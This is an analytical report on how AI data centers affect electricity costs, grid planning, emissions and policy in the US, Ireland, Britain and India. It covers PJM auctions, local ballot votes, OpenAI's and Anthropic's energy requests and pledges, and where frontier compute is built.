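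PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers add to capacity auction costs by calculating what the auctions would have cost without them. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) gives the monitor's estimate for July 2026 and reports that data centers caused nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. The data centers' share comes to about $110 a year over four years for each of the roughly 67 million people in PJM's territory, although businesses and data centers pay part of it directly.

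Some of this money is for sites that do not exist yet. The monitor attributed 40% of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centers that utilities expected to open in 2027 and 2028. Customers will owe the money even though some of those sites will probably never open.

Data centers account for a much smaller share of PJM's capacity charges and electricity costs combined than of the capacity charges alone. They made up 9% of total wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*). Those costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion, an increase of about $18 billion. Even if all of the data centers' share, about $5 billion, were new, it would explain less than a third of the increase. A politician can therefore cite the monitor to blame AI for half of PJM's capacity charges, but not for half of the rise in electricity bills.

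Golden and colleagues estimated the effect on wholesale prices by comparing areas near AI companies' data centers with similar areas elsewhere, before and after the companies released new models. Prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected part of PJM. The comparison controls for weather and other demand, but a release date is only a rough guide to when the computers were busiest, so the figure is better evidence of local price spikes than of a permanent increase.

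In parts of New Jersey, household bills rose by 20%, and both candidates for governor in 2025 made electricity costs central to their campaigns. Calvin Butler, head of the utility Exelon, warned that areas short of capacity could face rolling blackouts as early as 2027 and that all customers would have to pay more for new infrastructure. Exelon earns its regulated return on power lines, so it would profit from some of that construction.

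In November 2026, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily and would threaten reliability (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Removing data centers would lower the price for everyone else, but PJM would then have to find another way to supply them or make them wait.

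### Making data centers pay for their own forecasts

State regulators can put data centers in a separate customer class with its own prices and contracts. Three terms matter most:

- A deposit covers some of the utility's costs if the developer withdraws.
- A minimum payment obliges the customer to pay for most of the power it reserved, whether or not it uses it.
- An exit fee covers part of the remaining cost if the customer leaves early.

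Ohio tested this approach in July 2025, when its regulator approved a tariff for AEP Ohio under which new data centers larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, for up to 12 years. The utility's list of proposed data centers then shrank from 30 GW to 13 GW. Some developers may have taken real projects elsewhere, but the 30 GW forecast was still a poor basis for building power plants, because more than half of it disappeared once customers had to commit to paying.

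Even a strict contract can end before the plant is paid off. After 12 years, the $1 billion plant in the earlier example would still have $600 million unpaid. If the data center closed then, other customers would have to cover the rest unless the utility found a new buyer. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring a longer contract or by letting the utility recover the plant's cost from the data center faster.

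A 2025 Texas law addresses the problem earlier by requiring developers of large sites to disclose whether they have filed a similar request elsewhere in the state and to pay at least $100,000 for the initial study. Requests kept rising while officials were writing the detailed rules. The fee alone will not deter many developers, since $100,000 is trivial compared with the cost of a 1 GW campus.

The other main remedy is interruptible supply, in which a customer connects sooner but agrees to cut its demand when the grid is short of power. GridLab cites a Duke University study that found American grids could accept about 100 GW of large new users if those users were flexible. The cuts can be brief because grids are under the most strain for only a few dozen hours a year. If each kilowatt of AI computers costs $9,000 a year, leaving it idle for 44 hours, or 0.5% of the year, would waste $45,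 while waiting an extra year for a connection could waste the full amount. Most developers should therefore accept interruption if it gets them connected much earlier. However, a site that switches to diesel generators during the cuts would pollute its neighbors' air.

PJM's board proposed a version of this in July 2026, along with a backstop auction to buy new capacity that the normal auction had failed to attract (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). PJM submitted the auction plan to federal regulators in August. It said data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 and that the plan depended on states protecting households from the costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). The plan depends on states because PJM charges utilities, and state regulators decide how much of that charge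 each kind of customer pays.

### Ireland, Britain and India

Irish officials had less need of forecasts because demand from data centers had already grown. Data centers' share of the country's electricity rose from 17% in 2022 to 22% in 2024, and the grid operator had already largely stopped offering them new connections around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced that informal freeze with conditions. A new data center must provide generators or batteries that can cover its full demand, on site or nearby. After a transition of up to six years, it must also match 80% of its yearly consumption with new renewable electricity from Ireland.

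These rules protect the grid better than the climate. Many developers will choose gas generators, which can run for days, and the remaining 20% of consumption has no renewable requirement. Still, an Irish developer has to arrange a supply before connecting, whereas customers in PJM pay for capacity based on a forecast.

The British government wants more data centers and a cleaner grid. It has created AI Growth Zones, where it promises faster planning approval and better access to power. It also aims for clean sources to produce at least 95% of Britain's electricity by 2030. Developers have asked for 50 GW, but the government plans for at least 6 GW of data centers suitable for AI by 2030. At the industry's average rate of use, 6 GW would consume about 26 TWh a year, or roughly 8% of Britain's electricity. That is manageable if wind farms and power lines are built on time. Otherwise, ministers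 will have to choose between running gas plants more often and making data centers wait.

In India, where coal generates about three-quarters of the electricity, Tata Power and Adani both planned to close coal capacity serving Mumbai. They then petitioned to keep it open, citing expected demand from data centers, and the state authorities extended the plants' lives in 2023. The case resembles the American ones, except that the owners wanted to keep the plants running and the state agreed. Data centers explain little of India's coal use nationally, because air conditioning and industry, among other things, are raising total demand so quickly, but they can matter far more in a crowded city with limited transmission lines.

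### The local votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers on every measure except one in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, and five others banned all data centers. Some votes elsewhere were only advisory. One Wisconsin community decided to require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

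Mahoney (2026) writes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters were angry about utility bills and pollution. Others objected to noise, water use or the loss of land. Residents usually organize a vote only where a project worries them, so these towns are not a random sample. But in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so the opposition extends beyond the places that voted.

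A local ban can keep out noise and generators, but it does little about bills. Ohio belongs to the PJM regional grid, where a data center in Virginia raises the capacity price that Ohioans pay. A town that refuses a project may therefore lose the property tax and still pay nearly as much for electricity. State officials can do more, and several winners in Texas campaigned on data centers. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption that could cost the state about $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

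### How domestic arguments reach diplomacy

The United States used the same language at home before using it abroad. When the Department of Energy published its July 2025 report, Wright promised "energy addition" and blamed earlier governments for "energy subtraction". He repeated the complaint to IEA members in Paris seven months later. In January 2026, Trump renewed the energy emergency and described inadequate supply as a threat to American foreign policy as well as the economy (Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026)).

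This position is awkward for the United States, which is also the largest exporter of natural gas. If gas supplied half of the growth in electricity demand that Berkeley Lab forecasts for American data centers by 2030, power generation would use about 46 billion cubic meters more gas a year, compared with the roughly 150 billion the country exported as LNG in 2025. American producers can drill more, but households that already blame data centers for their bills may start to blame exports too. Joe Biden's administration paused approvals of new LNG export projects in 2024, partly over domestic prices. Importers in Europe and Asia therefore have a reason to follow the American debate over electricity bills before they sign 20-year contracts.

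The delayed coal closures also affect climate diplomacy. At half capacity, 17 GW of coal plants would emit around 75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 1.5% of US emissions. Some of that replaces emissions from gas plants, so the net increase is smaller. Trump has withdrawn the United States from the Paris Agreement, so it no longer has a target under it. Governments that still have targets can point to American coal plants when asked to close their own.

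Ireland and Britain are still bound by their climate commitments, and each new gas generator for a data center makes those commitments harder to meet. Darragh O'Brien, who rejected the draft pact at COP31 because it did not mention fossil fuels, is also Ireland's energy minister, and Ireland's connection rules will probably lead to more gas generators. Negotiators from gas-exporting countries can use that against him. He can answer that Ireland at least requires its data centers to pay for new renewable power, which the voluntary pledge in Antalya does not.

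## What do AI companies ask for, and what do they offer?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have asked the US government for faster permits, more power lines, easier use of public land and financial help. Both argue that the United States must expand its power supply quickly to stay ahead of China. OpenAI also argues that AI will make the energy system more efficient. Both companies have since promised to protect other electricity customers from the cost of their data centers. Those promises mostly concern electricity bills rather than emissions, and Anthropic plans to run some of its new sites on gas.

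### The race with China

OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) makes the fullest version of the competition argument. China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, more than 8 GW a week and about a third of total US capacity. Because AI computing needs electricity, OpenAI concludes that the country that adds generating capacity faster can also build AI faster. It argues that an authoritarian government can order such construction, so a democracy has to speed up its own approvals. OpenAI also expects the countries that export AI infrastructure to set technical standards and draw others into long-term alliances. It wants the United States to offer friendly governments chips, AI systems and energy technology together.

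A month later, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House science office to set a national target of 100 GW of new energy capacity a year. The United States had added 51 GW in 2024, so the target would roughly double the pace. OpenAI has called electrons "the new oil". In a filing to the federal energy regulator, it pointed out that China had 34 nuclear reactors under construction while the United States had none.

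Lehane's letter gave no calculation for the 100 GW, only that it would cover ordinary demand, replace retiring plants and supply AI. At the time, OpenAI itself had committed to 10 GW of data centers over several years, a tenth of what it wanted the country to build in a single year.

How much electricity the target would provide also depends on what companies build. At 100 GW, solar farms that average 25% of their capacity would generate about 220 TWh a year, while nuclear plants running at 90% would generate about 790 TWh. Berkeley Lab's forecast implies that total US demand will grow by about 230 TWh a year until 2030, with data centers responsible for a third of that growth. The target is therefore reasonable if most of it is solar and wind, but far too high if most of it is firm power. Latitude Media concluded that reaching the target would require the same investment in electric technology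 that China has made for two decades.

The comparison with China has similar problems. Most of what China added in 2024 was solar and wind, which generate much less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than the coal, gas and nuclear plants that make up most of the American fleet. China's data centers use only about 1% of its electricity, so it built nearly all of that capacity for other purposes. Lehane also wrote that China accounted for more than half of the world's electricity growth and that the United States contributed "just 51 GW, or 12%". The 51 GW is 12% of what China added. It can't be 12% of the world's new capacity, because the world total would then be smaller than China's additions alone.

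The gap in gigawatts is therefore a poor measure of the danger that the United States will lose its lead through slow construction, though none of this disproves that it could. A shortage of chips may limit China more than a shortage of power.

### How Anthropic arrived at 50 GW

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the US AI industry will need at least 50 GW by 2028. Unlike Lehane's letter, it explains the figure, which Anthropic reached in two ways.

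It began with three outside forecasts for 2028:

| Forecaster | What it forecast | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | AI computing equipment in the United States, without cooling | 56 |
| RAND | AI worldwide, from trends in chip production | 117 |
| Berkeley Lab | All US data centers | 74 to 132 |

The United States has almost half of the world's data center demand, so half of RAND's figure would be a little under 60 GW. The forecasts are less similar than they seem, because they measure different things. Berkeley Lab's range is its old forecast of 325 to 580 TWh, converted to gigawatts by assuming that sites use half of their capacity. SemiAnalysis counted the power of the computing equipment itself.

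Anthropic also worked upward from its own plans:

1. It expected to need a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028.
2. Four or five American companies with similar needs would require 20 to 25 GW.
3. Many experts expected that answering users' requests would take at least as much power as training, which brings the total to 40 to 50 GW or more.

This result depends heavily on the first two steps. If three companies each used 2 GW for training and another 2 GW to serve their users, they would need only 12 GW in total.

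Running at half capacity on average, 50 GW of AI sites would use about 220 TWh a year, a little under half of what Berkeley Lab now expects all US data centers to use in 2028. That is plausible, though on the IEA's slower forecast, American AI sites would reach that level around 2030. The 50 GW figure is also partly a goal, since Anthropic reasoned that the United States must keep pace with global growth in AI to stay in the lead. Anthropic later repeated the figure but expected the need "over the next several years" instead of by 2028.

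### What they want from government

The two companies' 2025 requests overlap, though OpenAI asked for more public money and Anthropic for more use of federal power over the states.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Faster reviews under the clean air and clean water laws; uniform rules for backup generators | One advance environmental review covering data centers in general; national security exemptions; faster permits for geothermal, gas and nuclear power |
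| Grid | Enforced deadlines for connections; a faster route for sites that can cut their demand; federal loans for power lines | Federal instead of state approval for some lines; authority to require a connection as a last resort |
| Public land | Faster environmental reviews for AI projects there | Leases on military and Energy Department land |
| Taxes and finance | Extend the tax credit for chip factories to grid equipment, AI servers and data centers; grants and loans for manufacturers | Loans and guarantees for makers of grid equipment and turbines |
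| Supplies | Priority access to turbines and transformers; a national reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials | A national reserve of grid equipment and turbines |

The tax request could be very expensive. The credit for chip factories is 35% of qualifying investment, so if it covered the full cost of a $45 billion, 1 GW AI campus, taxpayers would contribute about $16 billion.

Anthropic's request for federal land costs the government less but takes a decision away from local people. A developer on federal land doesn't need state or local zoning approval, which Anthropic calls one of the most common causes of failed energy projects. It argues that choosing sites carefully would spare nearby communities, and that federal approval of power lines could require developers to pay for them. The request is urgent because a very large data center takes up to two years to build, so a site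 due to open in 2028 needed its permits by 2026. Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months, though Anthropic says the United States should not copy a system in which officials often skirt environmental reviews.

Most of these requests don't specify a fuel. Anthropic asked for an "all of the above" approach and expected that solar, batteries and geothermal power might be the most economical for training sites in the next few years. OpenAI wanted federal support for fusion, geothermal, advanced nuclear power and long-duration storage, as well as priority access to gas turbines. But faster permitting helps whichever projects officials choose to approve. In October 2026 Congress was considering a bipartisan permitting bill. *New permitting gambit* (Geman and Harder, 2026) reports that four Democratic senators warned the bill could give President Trump new ways to favor fossil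 fuels. The senators wanted the Energy Department to begin restoring canceled clean energy grants before the first vote.

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI again asked for faster grid construction and also proposed a public wealth fund (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). Salvaggio objected that the company wanted governments to subsidize an expansion it would profit from (*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, 2026). OpenAI had argued for broad access to AI in schools and poorer communities, and then turned directly to investment credits for energy. Salvaggio replied that those communities bear the most direct burdens of data centers.

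### Promises about electricity bills

As electricity bills rose, AI companies began to talk less about China and more about the communities around their data centers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a plan for "paying its way on energy", according to Reuters' *OpenAI unveils plan to keep data-center energy costs in check* (2026). In *Stargate Community*, OpenAI promises that its sites will not increase local electricity prices, with a separate plan for each site.

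Its most detailed commitments came in the week of the November local votes. On November 2, OpenAI promised to cut power use at the US campuses it develops itself when extreme weather or another emergency strains the grid, Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, reports. Three days later it published OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which combines commitments to host communities with proposals for government. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) gives the main terms:

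- OpenAI will pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future campuses that it owns and operates.
- It will provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers are protected if it cancels or shrinks a project.
- It will publish each site's electricity and water use.
- Georgia Power may cut deliveries to a planned campus by up to 1 GW when demand is high.

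In return, OpenAI wants easier grid connections for sites that can reduce their demand. It asked Congress to speed up power lines and to restore and expand tax incentives for clean electricity. It also wants states to require similar guarantees from every large customer, which would stop a competitor from saving money by refusing to give them.

Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need, to bring new power generation online to match their demand, and to cover any electricity price increases they cause until that generation is online.

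A data center's effect on electricity prices is harder to identify than the cost of a substation. A 1 GW data center in the PJM region that paid $270 per megawatt per day for capacity would spend about $99 million a year on it. If its arrival raised the auction price by $2 per megawatt per day, customers across the region would pay roughly another $100 million a year. Nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data center, so it has to be estimated. Anthropic plans to do this with utilities and outside experts, but it has not published a formula.

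Both companies' promises cover only some of the data centers they use. OpenAI's payment pledge applies to future campuses that it owns and operates, but it also uses sites that partners build. Anthropic's commitments cover sites that partners develop for it, but it says only that it is "exploring" what to do about the computing it leases in existing data centers.

### Will AI cut more emissions than it causes?

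Lehane wrote that AI already helps engineers model the grid and forecast demand, and that more power for AI "will in turn make our energy generation more efficient". OpenAI also expects AI to speed up research on fusion, geothermal drilling and other new energy technologies. It gave no figures for either claim.

The IEA estimates that AI could save about 14 exajoules of energy in 2035, while data centers would use 4 and faster economic growth from AI could add 6 to 19. Together, these estimates give a rough range from a net saving of 4 exajoules to a net increase of 9. If companies achieved only half of the possible savings, energy use would rise by 3 to 16 exajoules.

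The savings also require many people to act, while data centers use electricity whether or not they do. A factory owner has to install sensors, collect usable data, train staff and replace machines that software can't control. A landlord whose tenants pay the heating bill has little reason to invest in saving energy.

Many of these uses, such as adjusting a building's heating, need only small specialized models, so they do little to justify a 5 GW campus for training a general one. The case for the largest models rests more on scientific discoveries, such as a cheaper battery or a working fusion plant. Those could eventually save far more than the IEA's estimate, but nobody can say how likely they are or how soon they would affect emissions.

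Critics add that AI also helps companies produce oil and gas, as in OpenAI's partnership with ADNOC. If AI led the world to burn 1% more oil, emissions would rise by roughly 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with the around 200 million tonnes emitted by the coal and gas plants that supply data centers. The oil figure is only illustrative, because extra output from one producer partly replaces another's and because AI can also help find methane leaks. Still, a company that counts the emissions its customers avoid should also count those from any extra oil and gas it helps them produce.

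### Yearly and hourly matching

Several technology companies describe their operations as carbon-neutral or fully renewable. These claims usually rely on renewable energy certificates. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity and can sell it separately from the power. A company that buys one certificate for each megawatt-hour it uses in a year can report that its electricity was 100% renewable.

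Hourly matching is stricter because it counts clean power only if it is supplied in the same hour that the data center uses it. Suppose a data center draws 100 MW around the clock, or 2,400 MWh a day, and its owner contracts for the same amount of clean power in one of three ways. For simplicity, assume that every day is alike and that any battery loses no energy.

| Clean supply | Contracted per day (MWh) | Matched hour by hour (MWh) | Yearly score | Hourly score |
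|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW of solar for 8 hours | 2,400 | 800 | 100% | 33% |
| The same solar with an 800 MWh battery | 2,400 | 1,600 | 100% | 67% |
| 150 MW of solar for 8 hours and 50 MW of wind all day | 2,400 | 1,600 | 100% | 67% |

In the solar-only case, the data center takes 1,600 MWh from the grid at night, and the solar farm sends an equal surplus to other customers by day. If gas plants are running all day, that surplus avoids about as much carbon dioxide as the night-time demand causes, but it avoids very little if the region already has more solar power at noon than it can use. Yearly matching therefore becomes less meaningful as solar power grows.

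Golden and colleagues call the unmatched consumption a "timing wedge" and define it as the average shortfall of clean power in the hours when supply falls below the data center's demand. In their theoretical model, a company that buys only separate certificates leaves all of its demand to the grid. A power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a particular plant, closes part of the gap. On-site renewable plants and storage can close almost all of it.

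The researchers then tested how AI affects real grids, using the same comparison of areas as in their price estimates. Companies rarely disclose when and where they train a model, so the researchers used release dates, including those of GPT-3, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2. They treated the months before a release as training and the months after as use. They also repeated the test with random dates and places to check whether chance could explain the results.

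Besides the price increases near data centers, the team found the equivalent of 0.5 to 1 additional power outage a year. Nearby fossil fuel plants also generated more electricity. The paper gives this increase as hundreds of gigawatt-hours in one place and as terawatt-hours in another. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper equates the increase with the yearly consumption of 45,000 households, which would be roughly half a terawatt-hour. Power quality improved where data centers had their own generation.

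These results support the claim that fossil fuel plants respond to AI demand even when the companies report fully renewable electricity. They are weaker evidence on which kind of contract works best, because Golden and colleagues did not measure how many new plants each kind brings about. The finding on power quality also does not prove lower emissions, since a gas plant at the site could protect the neighbors' supply while still emitting carbon dioxide. The models named in the study are several years old, so current ones may have larger effects.

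### What their contracts can finance

The companies' best defense is that their purchases pay for plants nobody else would build. A new power plant costs a lot before it earns anything, and investors want a higher return if its future income is uncertain. A contract with a rich customer removes much of that risk. If a contract lowers the return investors require from 9% to 6%, annual payments on a $1 billion plant repaid over 20 years fall by a fifth, from about $110 million to about $87 million, without any subsidy.

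Long-term commitments to buy power help most with technologies that cost a lot to build and little to run, such as nuclear and geothermal. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year contract that let the owner of a closed 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania plan to reopen it. The same year, Google agreed to buy power from small reactors that the startup Kairos Power had not yet built. An ordinary utility would struggle to justify an untested reactor to its regulator, but a technology company can pay extra for early units and, if they work, make later ones cheaper for everyone.

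The defense does not apply to every contract. When a company buys the output of a reactor that would have kept running anyway, it can claim clean power, but other customers rely more on the remaining supply. Buying certificates from an old wind farm adds no clean power either. A buyer can show that its money made a difference by naming the new plant and explaining why it could not have gone ahead without the contract.

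### Turning to gas

Anthropic's plans have moved away from the energy mix it favored in 2025. In its October 2026 share filing, it disclosed that some of its planned data centers would have their own gas plants. It warned that solar, wind, batteries, nuclear and geothermal power might not be available in the amounts or at the times it needed, or might cost more. Geman and Harder also note the risks it listed for gas, including competition for fuel and pipelines and contracts that would require it to pay fuel costs without a cap. Anthropic also warned in the filing that a hotter climate could raise the cost of cooling its computers.

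In November Anthropic agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas power, the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company, according to Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*. A gigawatt of gas plants running at 80% of capacity emits about 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, notes that the company has said little about the climate effects.

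In *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026), the campaign group Climate Power claims that Anthropic's air pollution footprint is larger than that of SpaceX's AI business, which runs a gas-powered complex near Memphis. The comparison comes from the group's own tracker and concerns air pollution rather than carbon dioxide alone. The two companies are also hard to separate, because Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in connection with the Memphis operation.

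On-site gas is consistent with Anthropic's promise on prices, because a gas plant counts as new generation and a site that supplies its own power puts less demand on the grid. On-site gas can therefore protect household bills while raising emissions. OpenAI is similarly building both gas and solar power at some sites. At Meta's Louisiana campus, the planned gas plants would generate nearly five times as much electricity as the solar farms, if the gas plants average 80% of their capacity and the solar farms 25%.

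Gas plants at data centers also make it harder for companies to claim low emissions. Under the usual accounting rules, a company can use certificates to lower its reported emissions from electricity it buys, but not from fuel it burns itself.

Older technology companies were already struggling to meet their climate targets before the largest gas projects began. Google aimed for net zero emissions by 2030, and Microsoft aimed to remove more carbon than it emits by the same year. By their own accounting, Google's emissions rose by 48% between 2019 and 2023, and Microsoft's rose by 29% between 2020 and 2023. Much of Microsoft's increase came from producing the steel, concrete and chips for new data centers, and buying clean electricity to run the data centers does not reduce those emissions.

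## Does energy decide where frontier compute is built?

Energy strongly affects which sites within a country developers choose for frontier compute (the largest concentrations of AI chips, used to train and run the most capable models) and how soon those sites open. It has much less effect on which countries get frontier compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that a country needs a fast-growing power supply to stay ahead in AI. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States but has about a seventh as much AI computing capacity, because it can't get enough advanced chips.

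### The price of power and the cost of waiting

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceX's AI business and is one of the largest AI data centers in the world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts its capital cost at $35.8 billion in the profile *Colossus 2* (2026). The site has 946 MW of IT power (power for the computers themselves), so the cost is about $37.8 billion per gigawatt. The calculations below also use two illustrative assumptions, a power price of $50 per megawatt-hour and a life of five years.

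1. One gigawatt drawn all year is 8.76 million MWh, which costs $438 million.
2. The site and its chips cost $37.8 billion, or about $7.6 billion a year over five years.
3. Doubling the price of power adds $438 million a year, about 5.5% of the combined cost.
4. If the chips have arrived but the power has not, each month of waiting idles about $630 million of capital.

A month's delay therefore costs more than a year's electricity. But the delay happens once, while a high electricity price lasts as long as the site does. Over five years, the doubled price adds $2.2 billion, as much as three and a half months of delay. A developer should therefore pay double only if the power arrives more than three and a half months sooner.

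More realistic inputs change the result only a little. Epoch AI also models a typical 1 GW site in the United States, with electricity at $83 per megawatt-hour, computers that draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and a cooling factor of 1.14. Those figures imply an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total yearly cost of $8.5 billion. How long the computers last matters more. The total rises to about $13 billion a year if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

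Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, modeled a 100 MW data center in ten countries. The American one is worth about $10 billion over its life, and they calculated how much of that value various setbacks would destroy:

| Change | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
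| One-year delay | 543 |
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| Electricity price 50% higher | 221 |
| Electricity price doubled | 441 |
| Loss of state tax incentives | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |
| Gas price doubled, at a site burning gas until it gets a grid connection | 20 |

A three-month delay costs about $590 million a month for a gigawatt, close to the simple sum above. Doubling the electricity price costs as much as about nine months of delay, and tripling it costs as much as 18 months, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that "time swamps every other factor". Cheap power is an advantage, but a country can lose that advantage if it is slow to connect new sites.

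The last row matters for the gas exporters' case. Developers will pay a lot for gas power that arrives early, but they gain almost nothing from cheap gas.

The model is a limited test of where frontier compute goes because it uses 100 MW sites, which are no longer large enough to train the leading AI models. It also uses the same Nvidia chips at every site, so it doesn't account for places where export rules block those chips.

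### Where the computing is

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and estimates of domestic production, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States.

| | AI computing capacity added since 2022 | Data center electricity use, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 46% |
| China | About 10% | 24% |
| Rest of the world | About 18% | 30% |

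AI computing has not followed the supply of electricity. China generates the most electricity, but the United States has roughly 17 times as much AI computing as China for each unit of electricity it generates.

The largest sites are even more concentrated. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the top 60 in July 2026. That count is less reliable than the customs data because researchers find American sites more easily. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar figures for China as a minimum. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database of 86 sites, covers only about 44% of the world's AI computing.

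Smuggling makes China's share of the world's computing capacity more uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the customs-based estimate missed all of these chips, China's share would be nearer 15% than 10%, still far below its share of electricity.

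Capital and ownership explain more of the pattern. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. They could pay for the chips, needed no export license to install them in the United States, and already had large data center businesses there.

### The United States: time to power

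The three largest operating AI sites in November 2026 were all American, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | IT power (MW) | How it gets its power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | Local utility's grid |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 | Gas turbines in Mississippi, with batteries at the site |
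| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | Grid, with on-site gas turbines for part of the first phase |

The ranking is uncertain. Another Epoch AI page gives 1,246 MW for Colossus 2, which would put it first. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the two figures for Colossus 2 differ by less than that factor.

Colossus 2 shows how much developers will do to get power early. Workers began clearing land in February 2025. The first 239 MW of computers were running by October, and the site reached 946 MW by June 2026. The company put its turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there rather than because energy was unusually plentiful.

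Phillips-Robins and colleagues think on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts but will be difficult at the scale of the largest campuses. Epoch AI calculates that Colossus 2's power equipment can support about 900 MW of computing, which is already at the top of that range. Others may not be able to copy it easily, because its turbines pollute, on-site power usually costs more than grid power, and new turbines are scarce.

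The need to get power quickly has also changed where companies build within the United States. In Northern Virginia, the main data center cluster, a new grid connection can take up to seven years. None of the three largest AI sites is there, and the five largest under construction are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee.

Network delay gives developers little reason to build these sites near users. A signal can travel through 10,000 kilometers of optical fiber and back in about a tenth of a second, which hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a model's answer. Training doesn't involve outside users at all. A remote site still needs fiber and workers, though.

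Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical American project in a state with favorable rules, such as Texas, takes 24 months from approval to running its first chips. That compares with 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If the American project took a year longer, the United States would drop from second to fifth of the ten countries in their model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

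Most American projects are therefore limited mainly by time to power, and public opposition can lengthen it. If a town turns a developer away, the developer loses months finding another site. At the modeled rate, a six-month delay to a 1 GW campus would reduce its value by about $3.5 billion. A developer could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a community's water system, schools or electricity bills and still come out ahead if that avoided the delay. This gives communities that object to particular harms more bargaining power than they may realize, though a community that doesn't want a data center on any terms has little to bargain over.

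Construction may already be slowing relative to the recent trend. The record for the most powerful site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin, the largest under construction, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If it sets the next record, the doubling time will have risen to about 16 months. But Epoch AI counts only projects where construction has started, so a company could still announce and finish a larger one by then.

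### China: plenty of power, too few chips

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's huge investment in power could help it narrow the gap in AI. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good test because it is one of China's largest and the region has abundant coal and wind power.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on each building to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapor showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with a combined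 computing power equal to 81,000 H100s.

That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye estimate a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so the share could be from 3 to 13%. They searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site's operating IT power as 170 MW, which makes it possible to divide the gap into two parts:

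| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 946 | 5.6 |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |
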